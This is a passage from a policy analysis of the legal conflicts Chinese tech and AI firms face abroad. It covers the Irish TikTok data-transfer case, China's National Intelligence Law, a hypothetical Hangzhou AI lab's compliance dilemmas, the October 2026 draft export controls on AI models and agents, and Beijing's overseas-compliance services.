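China may soon have further tools, including the countermeasures for platforms abroad in the draft E-Commerce Law. The Next Web describes that language as deliberately broad and suggests that the final version could differ considerably. The ministries' draft was still at an early stage when the consultation closed in August, because only the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee can amend the law. Chinese officials can already mention the draft in talks with Brussels.

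The second draft is further along. It would let public prosecutors sue foreign organisations and individuals for harming China's national or public interests, and legislators received it for a second reading in June 2026, according to CNA's *China is building more legal tools for foreign-related disputes* (2026). Chinese bills usually go through three readings. Under Decree 835, an injured Chinese company has to bring its own lawsuit for damages, and many would rather not sue an important foreign customer, a concern prosecutors would not have.

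### TikTok and the EU test for sending data to China

The case against TikTok in Ireland, where the company has its European base, shows the conflict from the European side. In September 2021, Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, began examining TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China. In 2025 it fined the company €530 million, of which €485 million was for the transfers and €45 million was for not properly telling users about them (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

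TikTok said it stored the data in Singapore and the United States, but employees in China could open it remotely. Under the GDPR, such remote access counts as a transfer to China. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025), the case was the first European enforcement action over data transfers to China and the first based on remote access instead of storage.

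A company that wants to send personal data out of the EU must first check whether the European Commission has recognised the destination's privacy protection as adequate. The Commission has done so for Japan, South Korea and the United States, but not for China.

Without one, companies mostly use standard contractual clauses, a model contract in which the recipient promises to protect the data to EU standards. The contract binds the companies but not the recipient's government, so in 2020 the EU's highest court decided in Schrems II, a case about American surveillance, that companies must also examine the destination country's law. If that law allows too much state access, they must add safeguards, such as encryption that the recipient cannot undo, to make the protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. If they cannot achieve this, they must not send the data.

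TikTok failed this test largely on its own evidence. It had given the regulator an assessment of Chinese law which identified several laws that differ materially from EU standards:

- the Anti-Terrorism Law
- the Counter-Espionage Law
- the Cybersecurity Law
- the National Intelligence Law

The Irish regulator relied on TikTok's description of these four laws and found that TikTok had not properly assessed how they affected the data. It did not declare the laws incompatible with the GDPR, so another company with a better assessment could, at least in theory, get a different result.

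TikTok's main defence was that the four laws do not apply to data stored abroad that staff in China only view remotely. This is not very convincing, because an employee in Beijing who can open a European user's record can also be ordered to copy it. TikTok also said that Chinese authorities had never asked it for European users' data and that it had never given them any. It pointed to Project Clover, its €12 billion programme to store European data in Europe and restrict access to it. Quinn reported in *TikTok Fined €530M by Irish Data Watchdog* that Christine Grahn, TikTok's public policy head for Europe, warned of "far-reaching consequences" for companies that operate globally.

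In April 2025, just before the decision, TikTok damaged its credibility by telling the regulator that it had found some European data on servers in China, contrary to its evidence throughout the inquiry. It said it had since deleted the data. In July 2025 the regulator opened a second inquiry to examine that storage.

### Where the appeal stands

The regulator gave TikTok six months to comply or stop the transfers. TikTok appealed, and in November 2025 the Irish High Court suspended the order until it could decide the case. The court heard that the order would cost TikTok $3 billion, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026). The judge thought the risk to users was limited and temporary, while the damage to TikTok would be nearly impossible to calculate. Ireland's Supreme Court agreed in April 2026, RTÉ reported.

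On 3 June 2026 the High Court upheld both findings against TikTok. TikTok had argued that a company need only satisfy itself that the data is safe. The judge called that unworkable, according to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), and held that a regulator may check whether the company's assessment proves its conclusions. A regulator that finds a gap in the assessment does not have to study Chinese law itself, which makes cases against other Chinese companies considerably easier to bring.

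But TikTok won on the transfer ban. The regulator had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, and it had not explained why Project Clover's privacy measures made no difference to the orders. The judge cancelled the orders and told the regulator to reconsider them. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (2026) reports that TikTok can keep sending data to China in the meantime.

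The size of the fine is also undecided. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* explains that the June judgment confirmed the regulator's right to impose fines but left the amount to be decided later. On 29 July the High Court referred four questions about the GDPR's rules on fines to the EU's highest court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court grants TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*. Such references usually take more than a year, so TikTok may not know the final amount before 2028.

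### The dispute over the National Intelligence Law

Foreign politicians cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017 against Chinese technology companies more often than any other Chinese law. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep its secrets. It contains no exception for data about foreigners or stored abroad.

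Beijing denies using the law this way. In March 2023 the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the government had never asked companies to collect or hand over data located abroad in breach of local law, and never would. China's Global Data Security Initiative of 2020 includes a similar commitment for all states. Defenders of the law also point to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations. Lawyers for the telecoms company Huawei argued in 2018 that the law did not apply to its foreign subsidiaries.

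Critics respond that whether a company could refuse matters more than the wording. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, which advises the US Congress, Cory (2026) argued that China has no independent courts to limit the state's access to data and no transparency rules that would reveal that access. He also criticised the Data Security Law for requiring Chinese companies to cooperate when China's security services ask for data, under Article 35, while requiring them to get permission before answering a foreign court. In his view, "no amount of corporate compliance investment" can solve this.

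Cory nonetheless concedes that public evidence does not settle whether Beijing deliberately gathers data through its companies abroad. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees, some of them in China, had looked up American journalists' TikTok data to find out who was leaking to them. This is the best-documented misuse of TikTok data, and it proves that staff in China could access user data, but no one has shown that the government was involved.

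Mao's statement is hard to test because a company that received a secret request could not disclose it. The denial also falls short of what the GDPR requires, since a spokesperson's promise gives European users no legal rights that they could enforce in court. The company therefore has to show that the data would be safe, and European regulators do not need to prove that China has ever misused the law. TikTok has not yet managed to show this, despite its €12 billion security programme.

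### One order for chat logs in Hangzhou

The imaginary Hangzhou lab, which has a turnover of €2 billion and no EU office, stores its French users' chats in China. A user complains that the chatbot revealed someone else's medical details. France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, orders the lab to hand over the chat logs of 500 French users within 30 days.

The order is valid under EU law because the lab offers its app to people in France. But the files are in China, and the CNIL almost certainly counts as a foreign law enforcement body, since the Chinese term (执法机构) includes regulators. The lab therefore needs Chinese approval under both data laws before it can send the files. Neither law names a single office to ask or sets a deadline for the reply, and 30 days may well pass before an answer arrives.

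Decree 835 is unlikely to matter here. The order concerns French users of a service in France, and the Ministry of Justice has made no finding against it. That would change if the French authorities asked for the lab's bank records or its contracts with a Chinese local government, because such a request would be much more like the JD.com case.

If the approval does not come in time, the lab has to choose which law to break. The maximum fines are:

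Refusing the CNIL: 4% × €2 billion = €80 million

Handing over the logs without approval: 5% × €2 billion = €100 million

The second figure assumes that Chinese officials would count worldwide turnover, although the privacy law does not specify this. Both figures are maximums for serious cases, and a first offence would probably bring a much smaller fine. The size of each fine matters less than whether the government can collect it. The lab's offices, staff and bank accounts are all in China, so it will probably obey Beijing and risk the French fine. TikTok has data centres and thousands of employees in Europe, so European regulators have much more influence over it.

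The lab could reduce the damage by telling the CNIL about the Chinese rule at once, applying for approval the same day and offering information that it does not store in China. The 500 users can also request copies of their own chats under the GDPR and pass them to the CNIL. The Chinese articles cover handing data to foreign authorities, not to users. But if the lab organised this itself, Chinese officials might treat it as an attempt to evade the approval rule.

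If the lab had kept the chats on a server in Frankfurt, it could have answered without asking anyone in China. It would also have avoided sending French users' personal data to China. The lab does this by storing their chats in Hangzhou, and after the TikTok judgment it would struggle to show that the transfer is legal.

### What a company can fix and what only governments can settle

Local storage works well for avoiding the Chinese limits on disclosure, which apply only to data stored in China. It works less well for the EU's transfer rules, because staff in China may still be able to open the data remotely. To satisfy those rules, a company must also block that access or limit it to versions of the data from which staff cannot identify anyone. This is expensive for a company whose best engineers are in Beijing or Hangzhou. The Irish regulator's new decision on Project Clover should show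 whether strong technical barriers can be enough.

A cheaper option for an AI lab is to let customers like the French company in Lyon host its open-weight model themselves. The lab loses the income from running the service but avoids most of the conflict between Chinese and foreign law.

If a company moves its head office to Singapore, Chinese officials can still give orders to a subsidiary or to engineers in China, so the company would also have to separate its systems. TikTok's American joint venture went further by giving outside investors control, but few companies would give up control just to satisfy a privacy regulator.

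Some records can't be moved out of China. When the European Commission asks about state subsidies, for example, Chinese banks, ministries and suppliers hold the evidence. Restructuring also can't help a bank if the United States threatens it with sanctions for serving an Iranian customer and China forbids it to stop. The bank can apply for an exemption or leave one of the markets.

The EU and the United States settled a similar dispute after the Schrems II ruling. The United States limited its intelligence agencies' access to Europeans' data and created a way for Europeans to complain, and in 2023 the EU again recognised American data protection as adequate. For such a settlement, China would have to accept comparable limits on its security services, which seems very unlikely at present. In August 2024 the EU and China set up regular talks on cross-border data transfers, but these cover only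 non-personal data, such as a factory's production records.

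## What does Beijing itself restrict when AI companies expand abroad?

Chinese AI companies can sell access to their models abroad fairly freely. They need permission to move certain technology out of China, and Beijing can block their sale to a foreign owner. The action plan calls for "orderly" expansion, but other documents contain the controls that give the word practical meaning. The Ministry of Commerce and the NDRC largely administer these controls.

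### Recommendation algorithms in 2020

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a short list of technologies that may not be exported at all and a much longer list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. Export covers any transfer out of China through trade, investment or technical cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

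On 28 August 2020 the Commerce and Science ministries added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted list. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, whose main attraction was its recommendation algorithm. The list did not name ByteDance, but on 29 August Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told state media that the company should study it and consider whether to suspend its sale talks. ByteDance said it would follow the rules.

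The licensing procedure gives officials a say early in a deal. A company needs preliminary approval, which can take 30 working days, before it can negotiate in substance with a foreign buyer. After signing a contract, it must apply for the licence itself. Beijing could therefore delay a sale of TikTok without owning any part of the company. When TikTok's American business got new owners in 2026, ByteDance licensed the algorithm to them and kept the original.

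### Meta's attempt to buy Manus

Manus, a company started by Chinese founders, makes an AI agent that attracted wide attention in the spring of 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and build the agent into its own products, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Southern Window.

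Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the NDRC's office for the security review of foreign investment prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was independent again.

In January the Ministry of Commerce had said it would check the deal against the rules on export controls, technology exports and outbound investment, and the Thai newspaper Nation Thailand reports that officials saw a breach of the outbound investment rules. It is a little surprising, then, that the ban came from the office that reviews investment coming into China, especially since Manus was by then a Singaporean company. Officials evidently thought that its Chinese origins still counted, and other companies that started in China don't know how long theirs will count.

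Fudan University's development institute criticised the Manus route as 洗澡式出海, roughly "going overseas by taking a bath". English speakers call it "Singapore-washing", meaning that a company moves to Singapore to shed its Chinese identity before it takes foreign money. 荣智慧 calls the Singaporean company a shell. That seems unfair to Manus, which moved its core staff there. Losing those people was probably a large part of Beijing's objection.

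### The outbound investment regulation

About a month after the Manus ban, the State Council announced the regulation on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July 2026. It has 34 articles, according to Jennings (2026) in the South China Morning Post. Companies must get approval before exporting restricted goods, technology, services or related data as part of an investment abroad.

The Chinese government can review overseas investments and transfers of assets abroad for national security risks. If an investor has broken the rules, officials can suspend the investment, fine the investor or order it to sell its shares. Nation Thailand reports that they can also unwind a deal after it has closed. A buyer like Meta can therefore no longer avoid the risk of Chinese intervention by completing a purchase quickly.

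The regulation also covers technical knowledge that people take out of China, but accounts of this part differ. Nation Thailand reports that companies in sensitive industries need approval to send technical staff to work abroad, give technical advice across borders or arrange certain training. The Charltons law firm, which Jennings cites, describes a narrower rule, under which investors must not use staff transfers or training to pass on technology or data that China prohibits them from sharing. Under that rule, an engineer can move from Beijing to Singapore but can't rebuild a controlled system there. The difference matters a great deal to a start-up whose main asset is its engineers, though a cautious one will ask for approval either way.

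Other articles let officials investigate barriers that another country puts up against Chinese investment and coordinate a response. Beijing could, for example, stop that country's companies from trading with China or buying Chinese assets, even if those companies had nothing to do with the barrier. Officials describe such steps as "necessary and defensive measures". Jennings' newspaper has linked the regulation to Manus and to the dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. Like Decree 835, the regulation gives Beijing a way to answer foreign restrictions, but it may make Chinese companies' foreign partners more nervous. Chinese investors must also cooperate when their government investigates.

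### The reported talks of July 2026

In July 2026 a news agency, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Ministry of Commerce had discussed limiting overseas access to advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, a Beijing lab also known as Zhipu. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says the closed-door talks began in June and included the National Development and Reform Commission. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials had published no rule, and the only written proposal came from a round table of legal scholars. Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear.

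Kendra Schaefer, who studies technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, discussed how the talks could change how Chinese labs release model weights. She said Beijing had to balance priorities including the competitiveness of Chinese models and the security risks.

In October, the state-linked commentary account Yuyuan Tantian indirectly supported part of what the agency had said. It reported that officials had started work on new export controls in the first half of the year and had consulted leading AI companies. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Dacheng firm who joined those discussions, said that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry developed and had accepted many of the companies' suggestions. This makes the reported meetings more believable, but it doesn't confirm that anyone in government seriously wanted to keep the best models at home, and the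 draft that followed does not require that.

### The 23 AI technologies

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce and Science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine (Announcement No. 48; 商务部, 2026). Exports of 14 would be banned and exports of the other 26 restricted. The headline of Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, is premature, since only a registration duty took effect that day.

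The main AI entries are:

| Area | Proposed ban | Proposed licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of the most advanced models |
| Agents | High-performing agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other high-performing agents |
| Chips and clusters | None | Design of AI chips; fast links between chips or machines in large clusters |
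| Cyber tools | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |

The terms "core data" and "important data" come from the Data Security Law. Core data bears on national security, vital parts of the economy or major public interests. Important data is a wider category, covering data that could cause serious harm if leaked. Yuyuan Tantian points out that a model trained on either kind falls under the controls, however small it is. A hospital model with a few billion parameters could need a licence that a much larger general chatbot does not.

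For other models, the draft restricts the core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The compute threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Few Chinese models are likely to reach it soon, because most of them are "sparse", which means that they use only a small part of their parameters for each word fragment. A hypothetical sparse model with 2 trillion parameters might use 50 billion at a time and train on 30 trillion fragments. By the usual rule of thumb, its training takes:

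6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10^24 operations

That is 9% of the compute threshold, but the model would still need a licence because of its size. 荣智慧 names three existing models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but is among the top ten. The ranking condition is the hardest to plan for. Testers disagree about the order, and it changes with every big release, so a lab could need a licence one month and no longer need it two months later.

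The conditions for agents are more detailed. According to 荣智慧, any one of these abilities is enough for an agent to be restricted:

- It can split a job into a chain of at least 20 steps with at least 80% precision, and at least 90% of the steps succeed.
- It can coordinate at least 60 agents at once, finish in no more than twice the time a single agent needs, and keep their results at least 85% consistent.
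- It can work with at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeed at least 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

These figures seem achievable for a good commercial agent, so this part of the draft may affect more start-ups than the part on models. A success rate also depends heavily on the test, since an agent that succeeds at booking flights 95% of the time may fail at most accounting jobs.

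### Why an API is exempt and a server abroad is not

Whether an export restriction applies depends on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said, according to 央视新闻. When a customer in Paris uses a model through an API, website or app, the customer sends a question to the provider's server and gets an answer back. The customer never receives the model, so the provider has not exported anything on the list. The ministry treats online software subscriptions and lightweight versions that run on a user's own device the same way.

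If a company puts a restricted model on servers abroad, the technology crosses the border. The draft covers this, but offers an "automatic" licence where the risk is fairly easy to control, such as when the company runs the model on its own overseas cloud. Officials describe automatic licensing as close to "report and export at once" (即报即出).

Publishing a model's weights for the first time also counts as an export, but the licence is automatic. Once the weights are public, the controls no longer apply to the technology. 荣智慧 therefore expects DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max to face no real restriction, while the closed ERNIE 5.0 cannot use the exemption.

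| What a lab does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access by API, website or app | Not an export |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Export, automatic licence |
| Gives a foreign customer a private copy | Export, ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights | Export, automatic licence |
| Supports users of weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

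The imaginary Hangzhou lab would not need a licence for its current model, which took a twentieth of the compute threshold to train, as long as the model has fewer than 2 trillion parameters and stays out of the top ten. Suppose its next model has 2.5 trillion parameters. The lab can serve French customers from Hangzhou without the Ministry of Commerce's approval, but their chats then travel to China, which is very hard to justify under EU privacy law. Running the model in Frankfurt would keep the chats there, but it counts as exporting the model. The lab should get an automatic licence if it owns the Frankfurt servers. If it rents them from an American cloud company, officials might not accept that as its "own" cloud.

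The French software company in Lyon would prefer a private copy of the new model. To provide one, the lab needs an ordinary licence, which requires a review and can be refused. It would be easier for the lab to release the same model publicly.

### Registration, and the wait for a final list

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the 40 technologies. This includes exports that were already under way on 16 October. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The company reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price. It must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

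DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, six days after the announcement, and then proceeded with open releases and licensing for overseas use. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) repeats this from Yuyuan Tantian, so both reports rest on one state-linked source. ChinaTechNews called the result an "approval". In their announcement, the ministries ask only for registration and give no grounds for refusing it, though a company would be unwise to ignore informal requests from the ministry after filing. Both quick cases also involve well-known labs that publish their weights, so they are weak evidence of how officials would treat a start-up with a closed agent and an American buyer.

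The ministries took comments until 15 November. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposals on 2 November, and no final list appears to have followed by early December. This wait is not unusual, since the ministries took almost a year to complete the revision they proposed in December 2022 and about six months for the one they proposed in January 2025. At that pace, registration could last well into 2027.

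### Officials' reasons and outside views

The commerce ministry calls the revision routine. It has adjusted the catalogue several times since 2001, and says that this change targets no country and that other major economies control the same kinds of technology. For AI, its main argument is that the technology could be misused. Xinhua quotes the ministry's spokesperson as warning that tools for writing malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure or military systems, and as saying that the aim is to keep AI under human control.

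Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also give an economic reason for the controls, which is that China used to rely on imported technology and now has some of its own worth protecting. This reason fits the entries on chip design better than the misuse argument does, since chip layouts aren't used to attack targets such as power stations.

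Analysts outside the Chinese government mostly see the draft as part of China's rivalry with the United States. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as the latest move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to that rivalry. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026) reports the views of two analysts. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees the draft as a response to Western countries' sovereignty requirements for technologies such as AI and telecoms, while Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, points to the growing fragmentation of trade, investment and access to technology. The article also notes that the US Commerce Department had earlier told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its strongest models,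 though the restrictions were later lifted. In one respect that order went further than the Chinese draft, which does not restrict the use of models through an API.

Yuyuan Tantian draws a contrast more flattering to China, arguing that Washington sorts countries into friends and rivals while China regulates the act of exporting by measurable standards. It cites the Biden administration's January 2025 framework for exporting chips and models, which the Trump administration dropped in May 2025. China's draft also treats countries differently, since the commerce ministry promises extra help with exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed.

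### Does the plan contradict the controls?

A start-up founder could reasonably find Beijing's policies contradictory. In August the Commission singled out computing power, cloud services and AI for support abroad, and in October two ministries proposed export controls on models, agents and computing clusters. The plan calls for more unicorns, but the Manus case closed off one of the main ways their founders and investors get paid. Different bodies also run the two policies. The CAC follows up on the plan and has reason to show that companies are growing abroad, while the Ministry of Commerce is accountable for technology lost abroad.

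A real contradiction is less likely because the plan makes support for AI companies abroad conditional on guarding against risks, and because officials were already working on the export controls when the Commission published it. Four days after publication, Trivium China also noted that the plan combined considerable support for companies going abroad with pointed language about their conduct there.

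Most of the controls fit a policy of letting Chinese companies sell services to foreigners while keeping the technology and its owners under Chinese control. Selling API access brings in foreign revenue and leaves the model in China. ByteDance licensed its algorithm but did not sell it, and Manus could move to Singapore but not join Meta. The draft offers automatic licences to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad or have their chips made there.

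Open weights are the large exception. Beijing gives open releases one of the easiest routes abroad, even though anyone, including an American competitor or a hacker, can copy a published model, and neither the lab nor the ministry can get it back. This suggests that keeping technology at home and preventing misuse are not Beijing's top priorities, presumably because developers who build on Chinese models give China influence that a closed model would not. This choice is also the easiest to reverse, since officials could withdraw automatic licensing for the strongest models without changing anything else in the catalogue. The July reports suggest that they have at least discussed keeping such models at home.

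## How is the plan's overseas part being carried out?

More than three months after publishing the action plan, the CAC does not appear to have issued the compliance guidance it promised. It has outlined how it will follow up on the plan. Other ministries and several cities have opened legal services for companies going abroad, but official accounts of these services don't mention the action plan, and some of the services predate it.

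### The CAC's machinery

The plan relies on the national coordination mechanism for informatization to bring ministries together. Coordination matters more for the overseas part than for most other parts, because a platform that receives a European request for records held in China may need answers from both the CAC and the Ministry of Justice.

In its August questions and answers, the CAC pairs its monitoring of cyberspace enterprises with "dynamic analysis". This monitoring and the CAC's regular consultations with the companies could be quite useful for compliance abroad. For example, if several platforms told the CAC that European officials kept asking for the same kind of record, the CAC could get one answer from the Ministry of Justice and publish it for everyone. But the CAC has not announced how often it will meet companies, how it will choose them or whether it will publish its evaluations.

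Local cyberspace offices are to hear about companies' difficulties and publicise policies that benefit those companies. The CAC's description does not include checking whether companies obey foreign law among the offices' duties. They would struggle to do this anyway, since an office in Hangzhou, for example, has no special access to information about how a local lab treats users in Milan.

The official summaries give no targets or deadlines for the overseas part and no public measure of compliance abroad. Other Chinese plans are more specific. *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) reports that the industry ministry's plan for the communications sector aims for 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing power (one EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second). The city of Beijing's digital economy plan labels each indicator "binding" (约束性) or "expected" (预期性).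 The city expects the digital economy to grow from 46.4% of its output to more than 50% by 2030, and sets a binding limit on the electricity that existing data centres use for cooling and other overheads.

The total of foreign fines would be a misleading measure of compliance abroad. The DSA fines on Temu and AliExpress were for conduct that began before 2026, so the 2026 total partly reflects how long the European Commission took to finish its cases. A better measure would be the share of companies that have appointed the representatives EU law requires, or the share of AI labs that have published training-data summaries. The CAC could collect both figures without help from a foreign regulator, and outsiders could check much of the result.

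### Which measures belong to the plan?

Four developments since August relate to the plan's overseas part. None of the official announcements or news reports about them cites the plan, though one comes from the same Commission.

| Reported in 2026 | Measure | Responsible body | Connection with the action plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October | Lex Com legal platform | Ministry of Justice | Similar aim |
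| 22 October | Legal service centre in Longhua | District of Shenzhen | Similar aim; part of a network begun in 2025 |
| 23 October | National Informatization Plan | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Same issuer and a shared goal |
| 8 December | Notice on services for companies going abroad | Eight national bodies, without the CAC | Similar aim |

The informatization plan is the most closely connected to the August plan. Xinhua reported in October that the informatization plan's goals for 2030 include a "marked" increase in the overall strength of cyberspace enterprises, using the same Chinese words as the August plan. The Commission's announcement names the informatization plan's overseas project, the "overseas development action for cyberspace enterprises" (网信企业海外发展行动), but gives no other details, such as a budget, list of companies or timetable.

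Another of the plan's seven projects is meant to ease cross-border data flows. It may matter just as much to AI companies, because Baidu's Luo Rong said in July that data transfers were a problem no single company could handle. Easier Chinese rules would solve only part of that problem, because a company could get permission to send data out of China faster and still have no lawful way to bring European users' data in.

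The CAC is also responsible for monitoring and evaluating this plan, probably with many of the same staff, so the August measures and the October project will likely merge in practice.

No province appears to have published a plan for carrying out the August document. Beijing's plan covers many of the same companies, but it names the city's own five-year outline as its basis. Companies have also said little about the action plan. 第一财经's *全球监管规则“碎片化”挑战下，中企出海如何筑牢合规屏障* (2026), published in September, reports executives' views on overseas compliance from a United Nations Global Compact summit but does not mention the action plan.

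### Lex Com

On 10 October, the Ministry of Justice launched Lex Com (法通), a national website offering legal services to Chinese companies and citizens abroad. According to Global Times' *China launches platform for foreign-related legal services* (2026), the site's legal resources cover 187 countries and regions and include Chinese translations of 976 foreign laws, 512 country guides and 140 sample cases.

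That is about five translated laws per country or region. This is a useful start for a company choosing between markets, but it offers little to one that already has users in France and must follow the GDPR, the DSA, the AI Act and French consumer law. The site also has 1,810 Chinese laws, regulations and departmental rules on foreign-related matters, almost twice the number of translated foreign laws. So it is at least as much a guide to China's own rules for international business as to the laws of host countries.

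Users can ask an AI agent questions and get quick answers "for reference", drawn from the site's documents. They can also send a question to a professional team, which reviews it and replies. Asking the team is safer when a mistake would be expensive. For example, the EU changed several AI Act deadlines in July 2026, and an agent working from an older translation could give a company the wrong date.

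Lex Com also offers training videos for the heads of companies' legal departments. Vice Minister Wu Yanjun said at the launch that the ministry would speed up research on a law to protect China's overseas interests. The same ministry decides under Decree 835 which foreign measures are "improper". A company asking Lex Com how to answer an EU subsidy investigation needs to know the ministry's bans as well as the EU's deadlines, and ideally would find both on the same page.

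Part of the content comes from the provinces. Zhejiang Daily's *企业出海有“法通”* (2026) reports that Zhejiang, home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, supplied country guides, cases and details of local legal services. It has produced more than 260 guides to investment and trade in specific countries and regions, and more than 60 compliance guides for important industries. It has also developed a specialised language model that connects to Lex Com, partly because Chinese companies often need answers outside their lawyers' working hours.

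### The eight-department notice

On 8 December Chinese media reported a notice on making services more efficient for companies going abroad. 法治网's *商务部等8部门联合印发《关于推进企业出海服务“高效办成一件事”的通知》* (2026) lists the issuers as the ministries of commerce, foreign affairs and justice, the customs, tax, market and intellectual property authorities, and China's trade promotion council. The CAC is not among them, which is a little odd if the notice is meant to carry out a plan the CAC drafted.

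Most of the notice concerns Chinese paperwork. According to *事关推进企业出海服务 商务部等8部门联合印发通知* (黄 and 谢, 2026), local governments should explain the required steps, connect their online systems and open service areas where a company can handle related procedures together. An electronic certificate for overseas investment should let officials share a company's documents and track its application. Regions can share useful practices with others.

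A company opening a subsidiary in Germany might currently deal with the commerce authorities about the investment, the customs authorities about exports, and a notary and consular officials about its documents. Under the notice, it should be able to start in one place. This saves time in China but doesn't change the subsidiary's duties in Germany.

Foreign law comes up mainly in two places. Local authorities are to guide companies in strengthening their compliance abroad, and 第一财经's *商务部等8单位发布通知 推进企业出海服务“高效办成一件事”* (2026) adds that market regulators will give more guidance on foreign antitrust law. The antitrust guidance could help Alibaba or PDD. Neither account mentions privacy, content moderation or AI law, the areas where Chinese platforms and labs have had much of their trouble.

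The notice fits the action plan's promise of a service system for companies going abroad, but it probably stems more from the government's October 2025 support plan. The Ministry of Commerce has been building such services for some time. Yicai Global's *China Launches National Service Platform to Support Its 52,000 Firms Abroad* describes another national platform, which combines policy information, foreign rules and risk alerts.

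### Cities had already started

Shenzhen opened a legal service centre for companies going abroad in December 2025. By mid-July 2026 it had eight branches, one of them in Harbin, according to Shenzhen Special Zone Daily's *精准理清出海流程 提前知晓合规要点 深企出海有了一站式法律服务* (2026). The centre's free AI tool answers questions about the law of 104 countries and regions in Chinese or English, with links to the sources. The city also ran nine legal events for companies in June, as 张 and 司 (2026) reported in *深圳为企业出海提供实务指引 本月推9场涉外法律服务活动*. Tencent helped to organise one of them, on investing in emerging markets, at its Shenzhen headquarters.

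The Longhua branch opened in October. Longhua News' *企业出海添“法”宝 五类服务来护航* (2026) lists compliance checklists, free 15-minute consultations and more than 50 AI terminals in neighbourhoods and industrial parks. The opening event was about cross-border e-commerce, so the branch may well help small sellers on platforms such as Temu and AliExpress. The action plan calls for this kind of practical compliance work, but Shenzhen was already opening branches before August, so this one should not be counted as a result of the plan.

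### Do companies break foreign law because they don't know it?

Some companies lack legal knowledge. In Linyi, a trading city in Shandong, an import-export company delayed building a warehouse in Nigeria because it did not understand the local rules on labour, tax and market access. It went ahead after lawyers from the city's legal service centre examined the risks and drew up a plan, 法治网 reported in *山东临沂：一站式涉外法律服务为出海企业撑起法治“保护伞”* (2026). The centre had handled 419 notarisations and 57 arbitration hearings by June. These figures show demand for its services, but they don't measure whether its clients broke fewer foreign laws.

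Larger technology companies also struggle to get the legal knowledge they need. 央视新闻 visited United Imaging Intelligence in Shanghai, a medical AI company with more than 1,000 employees that is expanding in Europe, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Its compliance adviser, Yang Mingru, said many of the problems were complex and new, especially those involving data and intellectual property. A Shanghai justice official said capable law firms exist but companies can't find them. The city has since published a list of 240 lawyers, arbitrators and mediators with international experience.

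However, complying with a rule often costs more than finding out what it requires. Huang Fanghong, chief compliance officer of the surveillance equipment maker Hikvision, gave the example of the EU's new packaging rules. To comply, her company needs exact data on the material, volume and weight of its packaging, some of which it has to get from its cardboard box suppliers. She said many small companies could not manage that. She also said compliance fails if managers drop it when they see the extra cost. Hikvision has an interest in rules that favour large companies, but her point about managers is hard to dispute.

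A company may also understand the law perfectly well and decide that breaking it pays. Suppose the Hangzhou lab from the earlier examples expects full compliance with the AI Act to cost €4 million a year. Its maximum fine is €60 million, and it guesses that it has a 5% chance each year of receiving one that large:

5% × €60 million = €3 million

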